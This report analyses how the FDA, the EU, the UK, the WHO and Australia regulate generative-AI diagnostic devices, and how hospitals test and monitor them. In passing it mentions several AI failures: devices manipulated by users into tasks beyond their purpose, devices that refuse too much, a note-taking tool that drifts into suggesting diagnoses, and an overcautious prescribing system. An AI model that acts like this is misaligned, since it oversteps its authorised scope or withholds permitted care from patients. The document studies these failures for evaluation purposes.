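On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper in which it asks the public 26 questions about such devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper doesn't communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications, so no company can truthfully claim that its product "meets" the paper. The FDA also states that the paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes.

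Formal rules may take years. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions. In 2020, for example, it began accepting plans for future software updates, well before Congress explicitly authorized it. For the next few years, developers may learn more about what the FDA expects from clearances like UpDoc's than from the discussion paper.

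### The two-axis grid

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each device function on two axes. The first is what the function does and how independently it does it. It has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

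Risk depends on both axes. A program that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than one that independently started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Even when a program only gives information, advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high risk.

The FDA would look at what an output does in practice. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Hall Render, notes that advice can direct someone without using the word "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also move from general information to instructions, so the agency would consider how whole conversations are likely to develop. The same output may rank higher if it goes to a patient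 instead of a doctor, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, because patients and generalists are less able to spot a mistake.

Diagnosis doesn't fit well on the first axis. According to Crowell & Moring, assigning a diagnosis counts as taking action, like writing a prescription. But most diagnostic chatbots only suggest diagnoses, which sounds more like providing information. A reply such as "this is probably a migraine" gives no instruction, yet a person who believes it will stay at home. If the person has a brain bleed, this reassurance is more dangerous than needless advice to go to hospital. The final version of the grid should therefore treat reassurance as advice not to act.

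Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or how much evidence each part would require. Companies also can't use the grid to determine whether their product is a device.

### Ten things to benchmark

The FDA proposes to evaluate these devices in two steps before they reach the market. The first, benchmarking, tests the device on many prepared cases without involving patients. The agency lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk.

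| Group | Element | Example of what a test could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising and escalating emergencies | How soon the device advises urgent care as symptoms get worse |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Whether users can manipulate it into other tasks, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
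| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and accuracy on the task | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether people with limited health knowledge understand the answer |
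| Generalisability | Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording and the order of findings |
| Generalisability | Results for different groups | Dialect, literacy and demographic differences |
| Agentic systems only | Planning and using tools | Whether a person approves steps that can't be undone |

The list covers most of the failures that researchers have found in language models, and it applies to the finished product. The law firm WSGR explains in its alert on the paper that results for the underlying foundation model are unlikely to be enough, because the instructions, search tools and user interface all change how a product performs. A company that builds a symptom checker on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, probably couldn't rely on OpenAI's test scores alone.

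However, the list contains no passing thresholds. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA does not explain how companies should derive their acceptance criteria. The missing thresholds matter more than the choice of elements, because an app that misses 5% of emergencies could pass or fail on the first element depending on who sets the limit. The agency does say that companies should set their criteria before testing.

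The FDA recognises that models' training data may have included public test questions. One remedy it raises is for independent organisations to keep secret sets of cases and run the tests. This would also make products easier to compare, since every product would be tested on the same cases. The organisations would have to replace the cases regularly, because a developer could gradually learn their contents by submitting one product after another.

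The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the device company and the developer of the model. The FDA would apply the same rule to a language model used as a grader. Innolitics suggests having experts grade 1,000 reports and training a language model on those grades to grade the rest. That would make large tests affordable, but even an independent grader can be inaccurate. In the chest pain exercise described earlier, the first automatic grader was much stricter than a physician. A company should therefore have experts grade a fresh random sample of the automatically graded reports, and state how often the experts and the model disagree.

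### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Prepared cases can't show how a device will work in a clinic, so the second step is what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Run the device on stored data from real patients.
2. Run it on live cases in shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
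5. Conduct a prospective clinical study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study, and it doesn't require one particular comparator. According to WSGR, a device could be compared with a reference standard, the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or the performance of typical clinicians. In some cases, the right comparison might be the care people would get without the device, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The choice of comparator can decide whether a device passes. In the Boston emergency study, for example, o1 outscored both physicians when patients first arrived but still missed a third of the diagnoses.

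The agency also notes that some products call for testing the clinician and the AI together. This should be the norm for any product that a clinician supervises, because testing the device alone can't show how clinicians respond to its advice.

### Two products on the grid

The headache app from earlier sections tells members of the public whether to go to an emergency department. A second product drafts chest X-ray reports, which a radiologist corrects and signs. The table shows where each might fall on the grid and what evidence it would then need. These are inferences from the FDA's ideas, and the agency has not set requirements for either product.

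| | Headache app | X-ray report software |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Gives information that directs an action | Acts under supervision, if the draft assigns a diagnosis |
| Consequences of an error | Severe, and the user can't check the advice | Possibly severe, but a radiologist also sees the image |
| Most important benchmarks | Emergencies, follow-up questions, communication, patient groups | Accuracy, measurements, calibration, reliability across scanners |
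| Clinical confirmation | Actors, then a prospective study | Stored X-rays, shadow deployment, then radiologists working with the drafts |
| Comparator | The nurse telephone line | Radiologists working without drafts |

The app ranks lower than the X-ray software on the first axis, but it may need the more demanding study. Stored records and shadow deployment are little help in testing it, because it has to ask patients questions. Actors can answer the questions, but they aren't frightened or in pain and don't have to decide whether to leave work and pay for an emergency visit. Only a prospective study can show what real users do, and the study would need nearly 16,000 users to measure the rate of missed emergencies precisely, as calculated earlier.

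Testing of the X-ray software can begin with thousands of stored images, where rare but dangerous findings are easy to collect. Shadow deployment would then show whether its error rate stays as low on the hospital's own scanners. The last study should test whether radiologists catch the software's mistakes by giving them drafts with known errors, including omitted findings, and comparing the reports they sign with those they write unaided. If the signed reports are at least as accurate as the unaided ones, the FDA could reasonably clear the software without a trial that counts deaths or hospital stays.

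The result would change if a hospital let the software sign its own reports. The images and the model would be the same, but the function would move to the last position on the first axis, and a study of radiologists correcting drafts would no longer provide evidence about its safety.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA proposes to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after launch. Of the agency's proposals, this one could change the most for developers. The FDA describes three monitoring methods: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after each update, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for gradual changes in patients, data or performance. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how to test them.

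Innolitics, which proposed a similar trade to the FDA in 2024, gives good arguments for monitoring but doesn't show that it can replace a study before launch. It points out that such a study covers one version of the software and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues through every update and can catch failures that nobody predicted.

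However, monitoring may be slow to detect a dangerous fault. Suppose the headache app has 100,000 users a month, 3% of whom have an emergency. The company believes the app misses 5% of emergencies, but it actually misses 10%. Clinicians review 500 random conversations a month, which include about 15 emergencies. They would need about 185 emergencies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about a year to collect. By then, the app would have missed roughly 1,800 more emergencies than the company expected. The reviewers would also have to recognise emergencies that the app had missed from the same transcripts, so the company would need to find out what happened to its users afterwards.

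The trade makes more sense for the X-ray software. A radiologist corrects every draft, so the hospital can measure the software's errors every day and is more likely to notice a problem before a patient is harmed. This measure fails if radiologists stop reading the drafts carefully, because they would make fewer corrections and the software would seem to have improved. The FDA should accept uncertainty before launch only where errors would be discovered quickly and a person is likely to catch them before they harm a patient.

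A company can already ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each one. But Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance. Some changes may not even come from the company, since the developer of the foundation model can update it. A contract with that developer that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change would help, whatever the FDA decides.

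### Confidential files on foundation models

Companies that build on someone else's model often know little about how its developer trained it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file, which device companies could refer to in their own applications with the developer's permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments to give notice of updates.

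Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. The file could save several companies from answering the same questions about the same model, and help reviewers judge whether the test cases were in the model's training data.

The main weakness is that the files would be voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer that earns most of its money outside medicine may not submit one. The files would also be confidential, so a hospital choosing between two products could not see either file and would still have to ask about updates and training data itself.

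### Should the FDA test software like a doctor?

In its announcement, the FDA says its approach is based on a concept "inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated." Doctors take exams that sample their knowledge, then work under supervision, and the public trusts them with cases they were never tested on. The FDA would sample a language model's abilities in a similar way. Innolitics lists three academic proposals that the agency cites for this idea, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

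The analogy is a good argument for sampling but a much weaker one for trusting a model with tasks that the sample left out. A doctor who can interpret a hard case can almost certainly handle an easy version of it, and examiners have long experience of how doctors with a given score behave in practice. Language models' abilities are less even, and their exam scores did not significantly predict safety in the NOHARM test.

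Unlike a licensed doctor, a model can also change overnight because of an update. Doctors spend years in supervised practice after their examinations, far longer than any clinical confirmation study would last. But a model can be tested on 10,000 cases, again the next day and after every update, which no doctor would agree to. The FDA therefore could and should demand much more of software in an examination than medical boards demand of doctors.

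In a 2026 letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, assessing the patient and recognising when someone needs more urgent care. Those tasks are close to the FDA's own elements, and the agency also wants to choose elements by intended use, so much of the dispute is about wording. The objection is stronger for a product that claims to handle any symptom, because calling it "competent in diagnosis" would be misleading if its developer had tested it on only 50 diseases.

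### What else the comments dispute

The public submitted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals. The Chamber supports the two-axis grid but wants objective rules for placing a product on it, with worked examples. Without them, companies might describe the same product differently, and reviewers might disagree about it. The Chamber also fears that sharp lines between positions would lead companies to design products to fit the lines rather than to address the risks. The first concern is justified, since it isn't obvious whether the headache app or the X-ray software gives information or takes action.

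The Chamber also opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a drug immediately. The contrast is fair, but it concerns how much the tool directs the user. When two tools give the same advice, the one for patients is riskier because fewer of its users can recognise a mistake. The FDA's suggestion to rank patient tools as higher risk is a sensible starting point, as long as a company can argue for a lower ranking with evidence about its users.

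Groups representing doctors and hospitals are more concerned about responsibility. They want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices because, they say, developers are best placed to evaluate them (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers know more about the model and can see errors across many hospitals. But a hospital knows its own patients and scanners, and it decides how long a doctor has to check each answer. Developers don't control these conditions, so they can't be solely responsible for them.

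This dispute affects the proposal to accept less premarket evidence in exchange for more monitoring, because someone has to do the monitoring. An earlier FDA consultation on the performance of AI devices produced a similar split. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules. If the FDA lowers the evidence required before sale without first assigning the monitoring to someone, patients could end up with less evidence and less monitoring.

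The agency's power to go ahead is also uncertain. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question its authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion between regulators. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. The American Medical Association's position in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is that AI can't hold a physician's licence. The FDA could therefore permit the sale of an autonomous diagnostic program while a state treated its use without a doctor as the unlicensed practice of medicine. Some states, however, have begun pilots that allow limited care of this kind.

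## What European, British and international bodies expect

Like the FDA, regulators outside the United States begin with what a product is for. They differ from the FDA mainly in who checks the evidence before sale and how much of it the public can see.

### How the EU classifies diagnostic software

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies to software that does more than store, send or search data and that its maker intends for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease in individual patients. A general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims is usually not regulated as a medical device, as in the US. However, the MDR has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasons a doctor can review. A tool that reads a doctor's typed notes and suggests diagnoses is therefore a medical device in the EU, even if it explains every suggestion.

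The European Commission describes class I as low risk, class IIa as low to medium, class IIb as medium to high and class III as high. Under a provision called Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

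Read literally, the rule would put almost any general diagnostic tool in class III, because any of them could contribute to a fatal mistake. EU guidance narrows this by making the class also depend on how much the software contributes to the decision. When the patient may be critically ill, software that only informs a doctor is in class IIa, software that steers the next step is in class IIb, and software that makes the diagnosis is in class III. This resembles the FDA's two-axis grid, except that the EU class already determines what the company has to do.

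The headache app from earlier sections steers people towards or away from an emergency department, so its maker would probably argue for class IIb. A reviewer could reasonably argue for class III, because a missed brain bleed can kill and no clinician reads the app's advice. The choice matters because class III normally requires a clinical study in people. The Commission proposed changes to the MDR in 2025, so a company should check the current rule before it plans its evidence.

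### What a notified body checks

The maker of a class I device can usually declare that the device meets the rules without outside approval. The maker of a higher-class device needs a certificate from a notified body, which the European Commission (2025) describes as an independent third party. The maker can add the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU only after receiving this certificate. EU countries appoint notified bodies, but the maker chooses one and pays for its work.

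The notified body inspects the technical files and audits how the company designs and manufactures its devices, according to Inderes' *Regulation of medical devices and diagnostics in Europe*. It usually reviews the company's test results instead of running the software on its own cases. A hidden set of test cases, like the one the FDA has raised as an option, would be a useful addition.

The files include a clinical evaluation, in which the maker assesses all the relevant clinical data on the device. For diagnostic software, this has three parts. The maker of the headache app would have to show that:

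1. the symptoms the app asks about are really associated with dangerous causes of headache;
2. the app reliably produces the intended output from what people type;
3. the output is accurate for the intended users, in the setting where they will use it.

The maker can draw on published studies, its own studies or data from an equivalent device. Equivalence is hard to establish for language models, even between two products built on the same foundation model. For class IIa and IIb software, a test on stored patient records may be enough if the maker can justify it. The regulation sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a randomised trial. A tool can therefore receive a certificate even if no one has tested whether doctors notice its mistakes.

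After launch, the maker must keep collecting data, report serious incidents and ask the notified body to approve significant changes. It must also update its safety report every year for classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act is a separate law that covers AI in every industry. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if it needs assessment by a notified body and either is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) links this status to devices in class IIa and above, which include nearly all diagnostic software.

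The maker of a high-risk device will have to control the quality of its training and test data, make the system log its activity, and design it so that people can oversee it. The notified body will check these requirements alongside those of the MDR. The maker must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, though, since errors planted in the advice misled even trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

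These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published in July 2026, are now in force. They moved the start date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and for stand-alone systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That list includes systems for emergency patient triage, so the maker of a triage tool should check whether the December 2027 date applies.

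In the final text, the EU rejected a proposal that would have removed most of these duties for medical devices by moving them to a part of the Act where its high-risk requirements would not have applied directly (Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). But the EU may still reduce the overlap between the Act and other laws, because the provisional deal of May 2026 allowed it to limit the Act where another law has similar requirements for AI (White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*).

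Devices already on the market when the duties begin have a grace period, which a device loses if its maker significantly changes its design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify who qualifies. The grace period will probably help makers of image classifiers most, since they can sell an unchanged version for years. Makers of language-model products will want to replace the underlying model much sooner, and doing so might end the grace period.

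### The device maker and the model maker

| Who | Main duties in the EU | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker, under the MDR | Clinical evaluation, quality system, incident reports | In force |
| Device maker, under the AI Act | Data quality, logs, accuracy, security, design for human oversight | 2 August 2028 |
| Hospital or clinic, under the AI Act | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs | 2 August 2028 |
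| Maker of the foundation model, under the AI Act | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 for new models |

A company that sells a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini is responsible for the finished product, including mistakes that originate in Gemini. Google doesn't become a device maker merely because another company uses its model this way. If Google itself sold Gemini for diagnosis, it would have the duties of both a model provider and a device maker.

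The EU requires model developers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, whereas the FDA has only suggested that developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file. But the information required by the EU need not include results on medical cases, so a device maker still has to test the model for the device's purpose. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, but these have little to do with diagnostic accuracy.

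### Prof. Valmed's certificate

Prof. Valmed, the product in the rheumatology trial described earlier, received its CE mark in March 2025, according to MedPage Today. VDE (2025), a German technology association whose experts worked with the company, calls it the first AI tool for clinical decision support certified in class IIb. Its stated purpose is to support medical professionals with recommendations, including on diagnosis. The language model searches a database of validated medical sources and answers with references, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

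The certificate therefore covers a tool for professionals who can check its sources. It is not evidence that a patient could safely use the tool alone, or that another product built on the same language model is safe.

The maker of a class IIb tool can keep the clinical evaluation behind its certificate confidential, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The clearest public evidence on Prof. Valmed is the randomised trial, in which physicians who used it were no more accurate than those who didn't. MedPage Today reported those results about 18 months after the CE mark.

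The trial doesn't show that the notified body made a mistake. The trial used only three cases, all of uncommon diseases, and a device can meet the MDR's requirements without making doctors more accurate than their usual resources do. The device's maker has to show that it performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A hospital that wants better diagnoses needs evidence beyond that.

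The certificate means that an outside body has audited the company and reviewed its evidence, that the product has a defined purpose, and that someone is legally responsible for monitoring it. iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark* reasonably argues that this is worth more than a general claim to offer "AI for doctors". A clinician still has to ask the company how often the tool is wrong, which patients it was tested on, what it was compared with and whether the tests used the current version, because the certificate is a poor substitute for those answers.

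Other certificates cover different tasks. In *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*, Tandem Health says its product is only the second language-model product to be certified in class II. The product helps with clinical documentation, so its certificate gives no reason to trust it with a diagnosis.

### The British position

Great Britain still regulates devices under rules based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI, including language models, as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A language model sold for diagnosis is therefore a device, but a general chatbot with no intended medical purpose is outside the agency's remit, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

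HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the agency recently explained how this applies to software that listens to consultations. Such software is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. Tandem's coding assistant is a class IIa device in the EU, so the UK and the EU may treat similar software very differently, although Tandem's product may do more than suggest codes.

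A bigger weakness is that many makers of AI products in Britain place them in Class I and declare for themselves that the products meet the rules. HTN reports that a national commission on the subject says this leaves a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits. A hospital offered a "registered" diagnostic tool should therefore ask which class it is in and whether anyone outside the company has reviewed the evidence.

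### Testing in the AI Airlock

The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and regulators work out together how the rules should apply to new products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Some of the products went through simulations only, so taking part does not mean that a product has passed a clinical test.

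Several of the seven were close to the line between administration and medicine. One was TORTUS, which turns consultations into notes. The agency wanted to know when such a product starts to influence diagnosis and needs a new classification. Another was Numan's chatbot for people trying to lose weight, and the question was which features would turn wellness support into medical care. NHS England brought a language model that summarises hospital stays, to explore how to improve it quickly and keep patients safe (Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*).

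The programme found that language-model products without active guardrails can start doing things outside their intended purpose. For example, a note-taking tool might start to suggest a diagnosis even though nobody had changed its software. A company therefore has to check what its product does as well as what the label says. The agency also warns against treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard, because users tend to check a system less closely when it has usually been right.

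Statistical significance alone is not enough to set the limits that trigger action after launch, because a significant change may be unimportant to patients and a harmful one may not reach significance. Suppose X-ray software reads 100,000 images with disease in each of two years, and its sensitivity falls from 95.0% to 94.7%. That fall is statistically significant but small. A doubling of missed emergencies in the headache app would be far worse, yet it could go undetected for about a year.

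These findings are not formal guidance. The scheme's third phase opened for applications in October 2026 and focuses on monitoring after launch. A related scheme for AI in mental health followed on 23 November (MHRA's *AI Airlock*).

### The 2026 recommendations

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations for new British rules. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, was one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial. The best known of these recommendations is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. Hospitals could use a promising new model early, under close supervision, and its maker would receive fuller authorisation only after showing that it works safely in practice.

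The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public way to look up a device's safety problems, and fines for companies that break the rules. Hospitals would share responsibility with makers, and their contracts would set out who controls which risks. This is a better answer to the American dispute over responsibility than making one side responsible for everything.

Staged authorisation could produce evidence that tests on stored cases can't, but it depends on supervision, which the Airlock found can weaken over time. It also needs a rule for when a system can move to the next stage, and that rule should require far more than the 100 conversations in the AMIE pilot. The regulator should set the number of cases and the tolerable error rate before each stage begins. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, says the real test is whether the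 health service has enough staff, skills and systems to do the monitoring.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but most of them are still plans. In the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the government promises only to explore staged authorisation. The MHRA is due to publish draft guidance on updates to AI devices by the end of December 2026 and to consult on classification in 2027. A full timetable should follow by spring 2027. Until the rules change, a company can't claim that its product has "staged authorisation", and self-declared Class I tools remain legal.

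### The World Health Organization and Australia

The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise governments but can't approve or ban a product. On 18 January 2024 it issued *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, its guidance on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of input, such as text and images. According to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, the guidance has more than 40 recommendations and covers both clinicians' use of these models for diagnosis and patients' use of them to investigate symptoms.

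The WHO gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards. It recommends that they assign an agency to assess and approve models for medical use, as far as resources permit. It also says that after a large-scale release, independent auditors should publish results broken down by groups such as age, race and disability. Neither the CE mark nor a British registration guarantees that the public will see such results. The WHO also wants governments to fund computing power and public data for developers who agree to ethical conditions. This funding could matter most in countries where few companies test their products on local patients.

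Australia treats software for clinicians differently from both the EU and the US. Since 2021, makers haven't had to put software on the national register of devices if it only supports a health professional's decisions, doesn't analyse medical images or signals from other devices, and isn't meant to replace clinical judgement. Unlike exempt software in the US, this software is still a medical device. It must meet safety and performance principles, and the supplier must notify the regulator and report serious problems.

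This is a sensible compromise for low-risk tools, because the regulator at least knows which ones exist. It protects less well against omissions, since nobody reports a diagnosis that neither the doctor nor the software considered. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) places health within a "whole of economy approach" to AI. It says that consultations found the existing regulatory system unfit for purpose and that the government had consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.

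### The approaches side by side

| | What triggers regulation | Evidence before use | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The maker intends the software for a medical purpose | Clinical evaluation, reviewed by a notified body from class IIa upwards | Incident and safety reports, audits, and AI Act duties from August 2028 |
| Great Britain | The maker intends the software for a medical purpose | Depends on the class; Class I makers declare conformity themselves | Monitoring and incident reports now; continuous monitoring planned |
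| WHO (advice only) | Governments decide | Assessment and approval by a national agency, as resources permit | Independent, published audits after large-scale release |
| Australia | The maker intends the software for a medical purpose | Depends on the risk; no registration for exempt clinician tools | Incident reports, including for exempt tools |

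## Introducing a tool and monitoring it in use

A certificate or clearance covers a product as its maker tested it. A hospital that buys the product still has to find out how well it works on its own patients, and then keep checking, because performance can change.

### Checking local records first

The hospital starts by testing the tool on several hundred consecutive past cases that fit its intended use, including ones with missing results and badly written notes. It gives the tool only what staff knew at the time. Clinicians who haven't seen the tool's answers decide what each patient had, and the hospital compares the tool's error rates with limits set beforehand. The hospital should keep these cases private, because it will need them to retest the tool after every update.

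A supplier's performance figure may come from a different task than the one its tool will do in use. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). In the company's proposal to the state, included in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), that figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. Those visits are weak evidence of how well the system can decide whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug.

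If the local results are good enough, the tool moves on to shadow deployment. Only after that should anyone act on what it recommends.

### Staged review in Utah

Once the tool's output starts to affect patients, a clinician should check all of it. Checking everything forever would cancel much of the benefit, so the hospital needs a plan for checking less. Utah has two public examples of such plans. The state can suspend some licensing rules for a company that wants to try out an AI service, and has done so for Doctronic's renewals, which began in January 2026, and Nolla Health's acne treatment, which began in October.

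Nolla's pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne, and the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company's clinicians take over when a patient needs any other kind of drug. The table combines the Doctronic agreement with Nolla's plan as described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

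| | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription first | First 100 patients, two physicians each | First 250 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect | 5–10% a month |
| Condition for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval | Measures named, but no pass marks |

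Nolla's first stage must also last at least four weeks, and its second at least eight. KSL describes the second stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

Reviewing cases afterwards is reasonable only if mistakes do harm slowly. A patient given the wrong acne cream may have sore skin by the time a physician notices a week later, but a patient whom a headache app wrongly told to stay at home could be dead by then. For the headache app, the hospital would have to review cases within minutes during the second stage, or skip that stage and continue to have a clinician check every decision before it reaches the patient.

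The 95% target is also easier to reach than it sounds. If physicians would give a prescription to 96 of every 100 people who ask, a program that prescribed to everyone would agree with them 96% of the time. A hospital should therefore count agreement separately for the cases where physicians would refuse. A system whose true agreement rate is 93% would also, by chance, agree with physicians in at least 95 of 100 cases in about 29% of attempts.

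Doctronic's early results use a better benchmark, which is how often clinicians agree with each other. They agreed with the AI just as often, according to slides from the State of Utah. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a physician, according to TechTarget. The state considers the system overcautious and welcomes that. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company. An independent evaluation has begun.

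### What a review of 100 or 500 cases can detect

By the same reasoning as for AMIE's safety stops, if the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability that at least one turns up in n reviewed cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the result for the numbers of patients in the two pilots.

| True rate of serious errors | 100 cases | 250 cases | 500 cases | 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
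| 1 in 100 | 63% | 92% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% |

Nolla's first stage will therefore probably expose a tool that makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100 cases, and the first two stages together almost certainly will. But the two stages would more likely than not miss an error rate of 1 in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for advice on acne cream, but a tool that advised 100,000 people on chest pain would make about 100 serious mistakes. John Whyte of the American Medical Association warned in Fortune about this kind of harm from small error rates at scale.

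These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the chance of noticing a 1-in-100 error falls to 45% after 100 reviewed cases and 95% after 500. For a 1-in-1,000 error, it falls to 6% after 100 cases and 26% after 500.

Finding errors takes even longer in the final stage. Suppose Nolla's AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reads 100 of them. If 1 in 1,000 prescriptions is seriously wrong, the physician would need about seven months to have an even chance of finding one. By then, about seven patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription. Reviewing every side effect as well should shorten the wait, if patients report them.

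The problem is worse when a tool covers many drugs or complaints. Doctronic's list has 192 drugs, including blood thinners and a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and the agreement sets 250 patients in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes the rule as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be a far stronger test. A hospital that introduces a general diagnostic tool has the same problem, since 500 reviews spread over 100 kinds of complaint average five for each. It would do better to start with one complaint and loosen review for each new one separately.

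### When the supplier changes the model

The hospital's contract, like a device maker's, should fix the model version. Suppliers eventually stop running old models, so the contract should also allow time to test any replacement. The hospital should record which version produced each answer so that it can find the affected patients if a fault is discovered.

Before accepting an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on its private cases and compare the results case by case. These cases should also include every serious error from live use. Suppose each version is right in 450 of 500 cases. The new version may still have corrected 20 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If five of the new mistakes are missed emergencies, the hospital should keep the old version until the supplier has fixed the problem. The new version should then go back through a short shadow deployment and a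 period of full review.

Doctronic's review plan moves from one phase to the next based on the number of patients, and it does not return to the first phase after an update. Yet Doctronic promises to update the system's safety settings regularly and to feed clinical results back into its training. The version that treats the two-thousandth patient could therefore differ a good deal from the one physicians checked for the first 250 patients.

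### When patients or staff change

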